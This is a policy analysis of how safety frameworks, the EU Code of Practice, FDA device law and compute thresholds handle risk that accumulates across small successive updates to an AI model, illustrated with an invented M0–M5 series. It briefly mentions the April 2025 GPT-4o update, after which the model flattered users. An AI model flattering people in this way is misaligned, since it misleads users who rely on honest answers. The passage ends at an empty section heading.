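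Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. If it judges that an internal model brings a comparable jump in risk, it has 30 days from that judgement to publish one.

This off-cycle trigger has a weaker baseline than the old rule because the earlier analysis can be in a system card or another public document, not just a Risk Report. If the developer publishes a system card with a short risk analysis for every update, it compares M2 with M1, then M3 with M2, and may never find a significant difference. The total change would then appear only in the regular Risk Report. The trigger also doesn't quantify "significantly", whereas the old policy specified a factor of four, even if outsiders couldn't check it.

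Anthropic also compares a new model with all the models it has analysed, not only those in the same series. In May 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Under such a rule, an update can improve greatly on its predecessor without prompting a new analysis, provided that a stronger model has already had one. That seems reasonable if the two models have similar safeguards and tendencies, but less so if the weaker model is easier to misuse.

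The need for a fresh assessment also depends on the quality of the evidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that several of the card's reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons or evaluations that the card's own findings put in doubt. The paper mainly criticises tests of the model's behaviour and doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters to the overall judgement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review in other cases. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also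 commissions a third party to check whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies mainly on capability thresholds. According to METR's extracts from the second version, published in April 2025, a model that reaches a "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. That version also covers incremental updates whose capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly. OpenAI uses automated tests to look for signs that a model may have reached a threshold, and investigates further when it finds them.

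M4 would probably not count as an unexpected jump, because a developer that had seen three gains of 4 points would expect another. Its score of 66 should still attract attention, because the threshold stays at 65 regardless of the number of releases. But OpenAI can only notice this if it runs the right tests on each update, which it failed to do for sycophancy in April 2025.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant level. A safety case is a detailed argument that the developer has reduced the risks to a manageable level. The company also requires one for large internal deployments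 of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, adds "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas so that the company can detect less extreme risks sooner. With only one threshold, a developer treats a model that scores 64 the same way as one that scores 50, and a lower level partly corrects this. If M0's developer had a tracked level at 58, M2 would reach it four months before M4 crossed the main threshold.

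Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, Meta publishes a "preparedness report", which contains its risk assessment and test results, when it releases a frontier model trained from scratch. It also publishes one for a significant update to an existing model if the update involves a substantial increase in computing resources or the model has crossed a risk threshold. Other changes, such as new tools, scaffolding or new kinds of input and output, require a report if they materially increase relevant capabilities.

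For computing resources, Meta compares the update with the cumulative total for the last version that had a published report. This is the right baseline for a series, because versions without reports don't change it. But the wording doesn't make clear whether Meta counts only the resources for the latest update or everything added since that report. For M5, the increase would be 10% if Meta counts only the latest update and 50% if it counts everything. The second reading, which compares two cumulative totals, is more natural, but Meta doesn't say how large an increase must be to count as "substantial". M4 would need a report in any case, because it has crossed the threshold.

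Meta has a stricter condition for limited trials, in which it gives a new version to a small percentage of users before general release. It conducts a preliminary assessment before the trial if the version is reasonably likely to be more capable in areas of catastrophic risk than those it has already trialed or released. Since the policy sets no minimum gain, even M1's 4 points would trigger an assessment. If Meta finds materially greater risk than earlier assessments indicated, it must add safeguards before starting the trial.

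Meta also updates an existing report promptly when circumstances materially change its view of the risk. Its examples are a major incident and a move from closed access to open release. Publishing a model's weights involves no further training, so it would not set off a trigger based on computing resources.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's Code of Practice contains the most detailed rules discussed here. Independent experts drafted its *Safety & Security Chapter* for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary but gives providers a recognised way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

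Under Measure 1.2, signatories run tests that are lighter than a full assessment throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their own safety frameworks. A trigger point may depend on time, training computation, the stage of development, the number of users or the tools available to the model. Signatories consider the results together with their monitoring of the released model and any reports of serious incidents. Depending on what they find, they broaden or deepen their assessment, or carry out a full one.

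In a full assessment, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It doesn't have to redo parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so repeat assessments take less work than the first.

Signatories must complete this process before they place a model on the market. Since the Commission treats M0 to M5 as one model, that requirement applies only to M0. For M1 to M5, Measure 7.6 determines when the provider must update its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the EU's AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. Every update to the report requires a full assessment.

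Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been "materially undermined". Examples include a material change in capabilities through further post-training, access to more tools, a serious incident, and the discovery that the original tests were misleading. For M3, the provider would have to consider whether an argument it made about a model scoring 50 still holds for one scoring 62. The size of the step from M2 doesn't matter, because the justification dates from the last full assessment.

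The Code's timing is also stricter than that of Anthropic's policies. If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update to the report, it must finish the full assessment and the new report before releasing the change. For other causes, such as an incident, the provider has a reasonable time. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month of the condition being met, and its Risk Reports may follow a release by several months.

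There is a calendar as well. Providers must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for a model that is among their most capable on the market, with three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed since the last report.
- The provider will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed assessment.

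M0's provider would owe an updated report at month 6, when it releases M3, and another at month 12. It could not claim that the model was unchanged, since changes are also counted from the last report under that exception. It arguably could not use an update due in less than a month as a reason to skip a report either. If M4 is the same model as M0 under EU law, releasing it doesn't place "a more capable model" on the market, although the Code doesn't address this directly.

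Between the six-monthly reports, whether an update is due depends largely on how the provider interprets "materially". A provider might decide that 4 points are immaterial at M1 and that 8 points are still immaterial at M2. Measure 7.2 limits this freedom by requiring each Model Report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. If one of these conditions occurs, the provider has grounds for an update.

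M0's provider could name a score of 60 as such a condition, and M3 would then need a full assessment before release. If the new report then set the limit at 64, M4 would need one too, and the provider would discover before any user had access to M4 that it had crossed the threshold. A vaguer condition would leave the provider to judge each release, but the AI Office receives the report and could object to the vagueness while the model still scored 50.

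## What an update is compared with

A trigger determines when a developer assesses a model again, but not what the results should be compared with. M3's score of 62, for example, is 4 points above M2's and 12 points above M0's, and it would exceed a fixed limit of 60 if the developer had set one.

Reviewers can judge an update against an earlier model, called the comparison version, or against a limit agreed in advance. The comparison version may be the previous release or the last version that had a full assessment.

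### How small steps add up to drift

Suppose a developer accepts any update that scores no more than 5 points above the comparison version. The table applies this tolerance to the invented series and adds a fixed limit of 60.

| Update | Gain over previous release | Gain over M0 | Score against a limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 4 (pass) | 4 (pass) | 54 (pass) |
| M2 | 4 (pass) | 8 (fail) | 58 (pass) |
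| M3 | 4 (pass) | 12 (fail) | 62 (fail) |
| M4 | 4 (pass) | 16 (fail) | 66 (fail) |
| M5 | 4 (pass) | 20 (fail) | 70 (fail) |

Every update passes against its predecessor, including the two that are over the danger threshold of 65. M2 already fails against M0. If $s_n$ is the score after *n* updates and *t* is the tolerance, a comparison with the previous release guarantees only that

$$s_n \le s_0 + n t$$

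whereas a comparison with M0 guarantees that $s_n \le s_0 + t$, however many updates there are. With a tolerance of 5 points, a series that starts at 50 may reach 65 after three updates and 70 after four. Nobody has relaxed the rule along the way, but the comparison version has moved up with the model.

A smaller tolerance doesn't prevent this. If the tolerance were 3 points, each of the five updates would fail, but the developer could release an update every month instead of every two months. Each update would then raise the score by 2 points and pass, and the score would still be 70 after ten months.

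The previous release is still worth testing, because comparing an update with it is the best way to find out what the update changed. If M3 starts answering questions that M2 refused, its engineers need to look only at the latest round of training. A comparison with M0 would mix the effects of three rounds. But it is a mistake to use the comparison with M2 to decide whether M3 is safe enough to release.

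The series can also rise above M0's level when each update is compared with the last fully assessed version. M2 fails and gets a full assessment, and if the assessors accept it, it becomes the new comparison version. M3 then passes with a gain of 4 points, and M4 fails with a gain of 8. For the series to keep rising, someone has to examine the model thoroughly about every 8 points and decide that the new level is acceptable. At M4, they would be deciding whether to accept a model over the threshold.

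With this method, the developer must keep the old model and the means of testing it for as long as updates are compared with it. Published scores may not be enough, as Anthropic's correction of its cheating figure for Claude Opus 4 showed.

A limit agreed in advance doesn't move when models change in small steps. But it doesn't flag changes that stay below it, and a developer under commercial pressure may be tempted to raise it. Raising the limit from 60 to 64 after seeing M3's score, for example, would allow the same drift that the limit was meant to prevent.

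The EU's Code of Practice makes such a move harder to hide. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Signatories must also keep a safety margin below the level they consider unacceptable, large enough to allow for improvements after the assessment, capabilities that the tests missed, and safeguards that users may get around. A signatory can revise its tiers, but it must explain how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

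### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code also lets a provider do less work on a model that resembles one already accepted as safe. The accepted model is a "safe reference model", and the newer one is "similarly safe or safer". Each label applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model may qualify for the risk of biological weapons but not for the risk of cyberattacks.

Appendix 2 sets these conditions for the reference model:

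1. It was on the market before the publication of the Code's safety chapter in July 2025, or it has been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models. It assumes the same for another company's model only if the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
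3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The newer model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. After identifying the risks, the provider doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, its scores are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor increase in capabilities that doesn't materially increase the risk.
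3. No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

Providers must allow a wide enough margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what they know about the reference model.

A provider that meets these conditions needn't have independent outside evaluators test the model for that risk before release, give outside researchers free access to study it afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider also needn't update the report every six months. It must still write a Model Report and justify both its choice of reference model and its claim of similarity.

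On a strict reading, M1 doesn't qualify when compared with M0, because 54 is more than 50. Few ordinary updates would qualify, since developers usually make them to improve the model. But M1's provider could call 4 points a minor increase and argue that a model 11 points below the threshold poses no materially greater risk. If M0 remains the reference model, that argument gets weaker with each update, because the provider would have to call 8 points minor for M2 and 12 for M3. If M1 could become the reference model for M2, and M2 for M3, the provider could make the same 4-point argument each time.

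Samwald and colleagues don't say outright whether a model that relied on a comparison can later serve as a reference. A provider could argue that it can, because the requirement to use outside evaluators includes an exception for similarly safe models. A provider that uses the exception has arguably completed the full assessment as the Code defines it. It has also submitted a Model Report, as the first condition requires.

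The stronger argument is that a model with a reduced assessment can't serve as a reference model. Under Appendix 2, if a reference model loses its status, the provider of a model that relied on it may have to complete all the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. This implies that a model with a reduced assessment hasn't yet had a full one. Under the Code, signatories should also interpret its terms in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a chain of comparisons would undermine that purpose. It would be better for the Code to rule out such chains explicitly than to rely on interpretation.

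The Code's provision on lost status is useful because it applies new evidence about a reference model to the models that relied on it. If new evidence shows that M0's risks were never acceptable, every model that relied on M0 is in doubt, and its provider has six months to find another suitable reference model or do the work it had skipped. Six months is a long time in a series like this one, which would produce three more updates in that period.

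The Commission also considers everything developed from one pre-training run to be one model. Read literally, Appendix 2 compares one model with another, so M1 can't be "similarly safe" to M0 when both are the same model. For its own updates, the provider would instead ask whether the reasons in M0's report still hold.

A developer can still use the comparison for a new pre-training run, but treating a series of updates as one model creates a different problem there. Suppose the developer trains a new model from scratch after releasing M4, and it scores 66, the same as M4 and 16 points above M0. If the whole series counts as one reference model, the developer might compare the new model with M4, even though the full assessment took place at M0. The comparison would then miss all the drift since M0. The sensible reading is that the reference score must come from a version that had a full assessment,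 but Appendix 2 refers only to the "model".

### From "safely derived" to "similarly safe"

The earlier *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) tied this relief to a model's origins. It told signatories to take account of "safe originator models" when they analysed risk, and it waived outside assessment before release for a model that "can be deemed sufficiently safe".

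METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* illustrates the idea with a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the third draft. The developer may skip some or all of the assessment for a model made through minor modifications to one it has already assessed, if the reasons for thinking the original model's risk acceptable "clearly apply" to the new one. METR gives the draft Code's "safely derived models" as an example. The sample policy also exempts safely derived models, and models similar to other safe ones, from outside assessment before release.

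Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, welcomed this part of the draft. Its comments, *EU AI Act*, praised the drafters for "avoiding duplication of effort for derived models". That is a fair point, since a developer that stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run shouldn't have to repeat months of expert testing.

The final Code has only the "similarly safe or safer" category, and it does not require the newer model to descend from the reference model. In August, METR (2025) renamed the corresponding section of its sample policy to match.

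Dropping the requirement of descent was an improvement, because descent reveals little about risk. DeepSeek's V3.2 descends from V3.1-Terminus, yet reinforcement learning made it much more capable. The final test uses scores and known differences, which are more relevant to risk. However, two models with unrelated training may get the same scores and still behave differently. The third condition covers this only if the provider knows about the difference or has some other reason to suspect it.

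Elsewhere the Code uses a comparison version that the provider doesn't control. Signatories must protect a model's weights against theft unless the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little. The comparison version changes whenever any company publishes the weights of a stronger model, so M4 could become exempt even if M4 hasn't changed and nobody has decided that a score of 66 is safe.

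### Clearance by similarity in medical-device law

American regulators have compared new medical devices with earlier ones since 1976. Section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a manufacturer sell a device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as a predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, they must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must provide evidence that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

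The riskiest devices normally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court cited figures of about 1,200 hours of FDA time for a premarket approval review and 20 hours for a 510(k) review. It observed that the 510(k) process assesses equivalence rather than safety.

A device that the FDA clears this way can become a predicate too. Device B may therefore enter the market because it resembles A, and C because it resembles B, without anyone comparing C with A. Devices on sale before the 1976 law can also serve as predicates, so a chain may begin with a product that never had a premarket review. The EU Code makes a similar concession to models released before July 2025.

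The FDA uses a stricter baseline for changes to a manufacturer's own device. Its guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device* (2017) tells manufacturers to compare the changed device with the version the FDA most recently cleared, not the version currently on sale. They must consider each change individually and all the changes since that clearance together. A manufacturer may make several small changes without a new submission, but it needs one as soon as the combined changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

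If a gain of more than 5 points counted as significant, the maker of the M series would have to go back to the regulator at M2, as it would under a comparison with M0. But once the FDA cleared M2 as equivalent to M0, M2 would become the baseline for M3 and M4. The guidance prevents unreviewed drift between clearances, but models can still drift from one clearance to the next because reviewers assess whether each update is equivalent to the last cleared version.

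*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) shows how far such a chain can extend. It examines the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared the implant without clinical trials. Its manufacturer, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, recalled it in 2010, after British registry data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years.

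The three researchers traced the implant's predicates, then the predicates of those predicates, and so on. The chain included 95 devices and went back more than five decades. Some of the earliest were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. Part of the case for the ASR XL's safety therefore relied on products with a poor record. The implant also combined features of several predecessors, and showing that each part resembles an older one doesn't show that the parts work well together.

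The researchers chose this single case because the implant had failed, and many harmless devices presumably have ancestries just as long. The case shows that a regulator can approve every step and still end up with an untested product, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

Defenders of the 510(k) route have relied mainly on its overall record. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Congress in 2011 that more than 99% of the clearances he had examined never led to a recall in the most serious class. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), by Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, reports that of the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most serious, 80 involved devices cleared through 510(k). These findings are compatible, because far more devices go through 510(k) than through premarket approval. A low failure rate is less reassuring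 for AI, where one release can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, as the GPT-4o update did.

In the same year the US Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended replacing the 510(k) process, arguing that a test of equivalence can't establish safety. It said it wasn't calling the devices already on the market unsafe. The FDA chose to keep the process and repair it. In 2016 it began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, which meant asking for direct evidence where comparison had failed. In 2023 it published draft guidance encouraging manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or a recall caused by their design.

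The EU Code partly protects against a chain like the one behind the ASR XL. A newer model's scores should be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases, and a reference model can lose its status. But Appendix 2 does not require a provider to use the same reference model for every risk. A model could qualify by comparison with one earlier model for biology and another for cyberattacks, much as the hip's design drew on several older ones. The provider would then have no single earlier model that was safe in both respects, and might miss dangers that arise from the combination.

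### Changes approved in advance

Device law also allows a change to be compared with a plan approved in advance instead of with an earlier product. Since December 2022, the FDA has had explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. If the manufacturer later makes a change that the plan covers, in the way the plan describes, it doesn't need a new submission. This suits AI devices, which manufacturers often want to retrain on new data.

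The FDA set out what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024). A plan has three parts:

- A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results that the new version must achieve before its release.
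- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, of how the changes affect one another, and of their combined effect.

A company that makes software to look for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new scanner models. It could promise to release the retrained version only if that version misses no more strokes than the original did on a fixed set of test scans. The regulator accepts this limit before anyone knows what the update will look like, so the company can't adjust the limit to suit the result.

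The law also prevents these plans from starting a chain. When a device with such a plan is the predicate for another device, the FDA may use only the version it cleared or approved, without the changes made later under the plan. In the M series, the FDA would compare a later product with M0 even if a plan had covered all five updates.

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. If the provider determined a change at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation, the change isn't a substantial modification and doesn't require a new assessment. The documentation must also explain the technical means of keeping the system compliant. CERRE's recalibrated hospital system would fit this approach, which is consistent with the definition of substantial modification in Article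 3(23).

General-purpose models have no equivalent. The closest provision in the Code requires providers to describe, in each Model Report, how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capabilities and tendencies. M0's report would therefore have to outline the plans for M1 to M3. But this description is high-level and sets no binding limits, and receiving it does not mean the AI Office has approved the updates.

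In their framework for modified models, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that a developer can put bounds on the behavioural effect of fine-tuning beforehand. They propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed after the modification is made. Their doubt is well founded for general-purpose models. The maker of stroke software can list the important ways in which it might get worse because it has only one task, but a language model has so many uses that training aimed at one may affect others that nobody thought to mention in a plan. For example, OpenAI expected its April 2025 changes to make GPT-4o more helpful, but the updated model flattered people.

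The doubt is most damaging to a plan that approves a kind of training, such as "fine-tuning on up to a billion tokens of medical text", on the assumption that its effects will be small. It matters less for a plan that sets a limit on results and requires a test of every update before release. M0's developer can promise not to release any model that scores above 60 without a full assessment, even if it can't predict M3's score, because it can measure that score before deciding whether to release M3.

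Such a promise works only for behaviour that the developer has thought to test. A limit on dangerous biological knowledge would have stopped M3 but would have let the sycophantic GPT-4o through. A developer that uses limits agreed in advance still needs some open-ended testing of each update and a broader comparison with the last fully assessed version, to look for changes that its limits don't cover.

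## Adding up the effects of successive updates

To compare M5 with M0, a developer could add up the computation used in the five updates, estimate the gains from better methods, record how the model's behaviour has changed, or test M5 directly for the dangerous ability. Legislators have mostly chosen to count computation, which is the easiest of these to total but the least reliable indicator of danger.

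### Cumulative compute

Cumulative compute is all the computation counted towards a model's training, including its updates. In the EU, a model whose total exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

M0 already exceeds the EU's threshold. California's compute total explicitly includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". M2's total is 9.6×10^25 FLOP and M3's is 1.04×10^26, so M3 is the first frontier model in the series under California law. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases M3, even though the update from M2 to M3 was no larger than either of the two before it.

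The European Commission also expects providers to keep a running total. They should estimate a model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, they should keep monitoring the total over the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will. A series a tenth the size of the M series would start at 8×10^24 FLOP and cross the threshold at its third update, so its provider would have to notify the Commission long after the first release.

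That provider could argue that its model is an exception because it isn't among the most advanced and poses no systemic risk. If the European Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. An exemption for the first model in a series therefore doesn't automatically cover a much stronger fifth model.

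The two jurisdictions differ in how much detail they give on what belongs in the total.

| Computation spent on | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Need not count | Not mentioned |
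| Training the branches behind merged weights | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests, and experiments whose results the developer discards | Need not count | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data, or training material written by a model, can make a large difference to the total. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100, because the developer needed them all to find the 10. Suppose that each update in the M series also required 1.6×10^25 FLOP to generate private training data. Under the EU's method, M1's total would already be 1.04×10^26 FLOP, which M3 reaches if only training counts. California's wording is broad enough for a regulator to argue that data generation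 belongs in the total, but a developer could argue the opposite.

If the EU counted a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total, capable students would no longer have low totals. But a tiny student of M5 with modest abilities would then have a larger total than M5 itself. New York's original RAISE Act instead covered distilled models in a separate provision. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act dropped this provision, as well as the minimum training cost attached to the original 10^26 threshold.

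California's definition of a developer leaves another gap. A frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computation on a frontier model to meet the threshold. If another company takes M0 and makes the first three updates, M3 has a total of 1.04×10^26 FLOP, but that company used only 2.4×10^25 and M0's developer 8×10^25. On a literal reading, M3 would be a frontier model without a frontier developer. But because the definition includes computation a person "intends to use", M0's developer might count as a frontier developer well before releasing M3 if it had planned from the start to make all the updates itself.

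### How developers estimate the total

Developers rarely count operations one by one. The European Commission describes two ways to estimate them. One uses the hardware:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they ran in seconds, *H* is the number of operations each could perform per second at best, and *U* is the share of that capacity the developer actually used. The other method uses the design of the model. For many large language models, the total is roughly

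$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in training. If M0 had 200 billion weights, an update on 6.7 trillion tokens would take about 8×10^24 FLOP, the amount in the example. A developer can apply either formula to each update and add the results.

M3 is only 4% over California's threshold, so a small error could change which model crosses it first. If M0's true figure were 7.2×10^25 FLOP instead of 8×10^25, M3 would be under the threshold and M4 would be the first to cross it.

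The thresholds may also change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023, but it hadn't committed to doing so. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions in SB 53. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) predicts that the law's scope will evolve as a result. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. This is hard to do with cumulative compute, since only the developer has the records.

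Measuring training computation still has advantages. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test. The figure also reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data. But the European Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate over a series of updates, because better methods can raise a model's test scores with little extra training.

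### Effective compute

A raw total counts every operation the same, whether the training run was wasteful or efficient. Effective compute corrects for this by counting better methods as extra computation.

The corresponding measure for a single improvement is the compute-equivalent gain. It comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, who wanted a common unit for very different ways of improving a finished model. To find the gain, a researcher proceeds as follows:

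1. Test models trained by the old method with different amounts of computation, and plot their scores against those amounts.
2. Apply the improvement to one of the models and test it again.
3. Find the point on the curve where the old method would have reached the new score, and divide that amount of computation by the amount the model actually had.

If $S(C)$ is the score that the old method reaches with computation *C*, and the improved model scores $s'$, the gain *G* is the number that satisfies

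$$S(G \cdot C) = s'$$

In the M series, a 4-point increase corresponds to a 1.35-fold increase in effective compute. If that relationship holds along the whole curve, each doubling of effective compute corresponds to about 9 points.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results for five kinds of improvement: tools, better prompts, scaffolding, picking the best of several answers, and generating better training data. Most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning involved typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training. A fivefold gain would raise M0 by about 21 points, from 50 to 71, in one step. If each change used 1%, the developer could make 25 of them before M0's total computation exceeded California's threshold.

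Those figures are some evidence that cheap changes can matter, but weaker evidence of what any particular update will do. The survey involved no new experiments, and researchers who publish a new technique tend to choose benchmarks on which it works. A technique that produces a fivefold gain in mathematics may produce none in biology. The cost estimate is also out of date for major updates, because DeepSeek now spends the equivalent of more than a tenth of its pre-training budget on post-training.

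### Why gains multiply, and when they don't

A compute-equivalent gain is a ratio, so successive gains multiply. M1 performs like an old-method model with 1.35 times M0's computation. If the second update also brings a gain of 1.35, M2 performs like an old-method model with 1.35 × 1.35, or about 1.82, times M0's computation.

| Model | Cumulative compute (FLOP) | Relative to M0 | Effective compute, relative to M0 |
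|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 8.0×10^25 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| M1 | 8.8×10^25 | 1.1 | 1.35 |
| M2 | 9.6×10^25 | 1.2 | 1.82 |
| M3 | 1.04×10^26 | 1.3 | 2.46 |
| M4 | 1.12×10^26 | 1.4 | 3.32 |
| M5 | 1.20×10^26 | 1.5 | 4.48 |

Five successive gains of 35% multiply to put M5 at about 4.5 times M0, which is past Anthropic's old fourfold trigger. Adding the gains instead would give only 2.75 times M0 and wrongly suggest that M5 hadn't reached the trigger. Extra training accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the total gain, and better methods account for a factor of about 3.

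Multiplying the gains is accurate only if each method helps just as much when the others are already in place, and often it doesn't. Suppose a model gets 40 questions out of 100 wrong, 20 of them through carelessness. One update trains it to check its work and fixes 15 of the careless mistakes. Another makes it write several answers and choose the most common, which by itself would fix 16 of them. Together the updates can fix at most 20 careless mistakes, not 31. Because the two gains overlap, multiplying them would exaggerate the model's progress.

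Adding up separately measured gains can also underestimate the total. A model that can't write database queries may gain little from access to a laboratory database, and training it to write queries may add little if it has no database to use. A developer that measured each change alone would find two small gains and miss a large combined one. This matters more for safety than overlap does, because an underestimate may mean that no assessment takes place, while an overestimate leads to an unnecessary one.

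For both reasons, the product of the separate gains is only an estimate. The developer can check it by measuring the gain from M0 to M5 in one step, but only if the curve extends far enough. To say that M5's effective compute is 4.48 times M0's, the developer needs to know how a model trained with the old methods would perform with about 3.6×10^26 FLOP. Nobody is likely to train such a model just to find out, so developers extrapolate from smaller ones, and the result becomes less reliable as the series grows.

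### Measuring changes in capability

Effective compute expresses a series in one number, which hides what kind of ability has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead propose comparing profiles that list a model's level in several capabilities. They take the method from Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, who began with 14 cognitive abilities and reduced them to four domains to save developers work:

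- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Each test question has a rating for how much it demands of an ability. A model's level in that ability depends on how often it succeeds as the demands rise.

If $C_o$ is the original model's profile and $C_a$ is the altered model's, there are two simple ways to measure the distance between them. The L1 distance adds up the changes in all *n* capabilities, ignoring whether each went up or down:

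$$d_1(C_o, C_a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

The L∞ distance is the largest change in any one capability:

$$d_\infty(C_o, C_a) = \max_{i} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

Suppose a model starts at level 3 in all four domains. One update raises the first domain to 3.4, a second raises the second domain to 3.4, and a third lowers the first domain back to 3.

| After | Profile | L1 distance from start | L∞ distance from start | Sum of L1 steps |
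|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update | (3.4, 3, 3, 3) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second update | (3.4, 3.4, 3, 3) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third update | (3, 3.4, 3, 3) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

After two updates, the L1 distance from the start is 0.8, the sum of the two steps. The L∞ distance is still 0.4, so a reviewer who used it would conclude that the second update had added nothing. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1 because it adds up correctly as long as successive updates affect different capabilities or move the same capability in the same direction. They point out that straight-line distance doesn't have this property. In the example, it would be about 0.57 after two steps of 0.4.

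The third update breaks the condition. The steps now sum to 1.2, although the model is only 0.4 away from where it started. The direct distance is the better measure of how different the model now is, but the sum is still useful because the direct L1 distance can never be larger than it. If a developer has measured every step and the sum is under the agreed limit, the total change must be too, and the developer doesn't need to test the original again. If the sum goes over the limit, the developer should compare the original and current models directly.

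A limit on L∞ is still useful because it prevents a large rise in one capability while the others stay the same, which a generous limit on the L1 total might allow.

### What the profiles can miss

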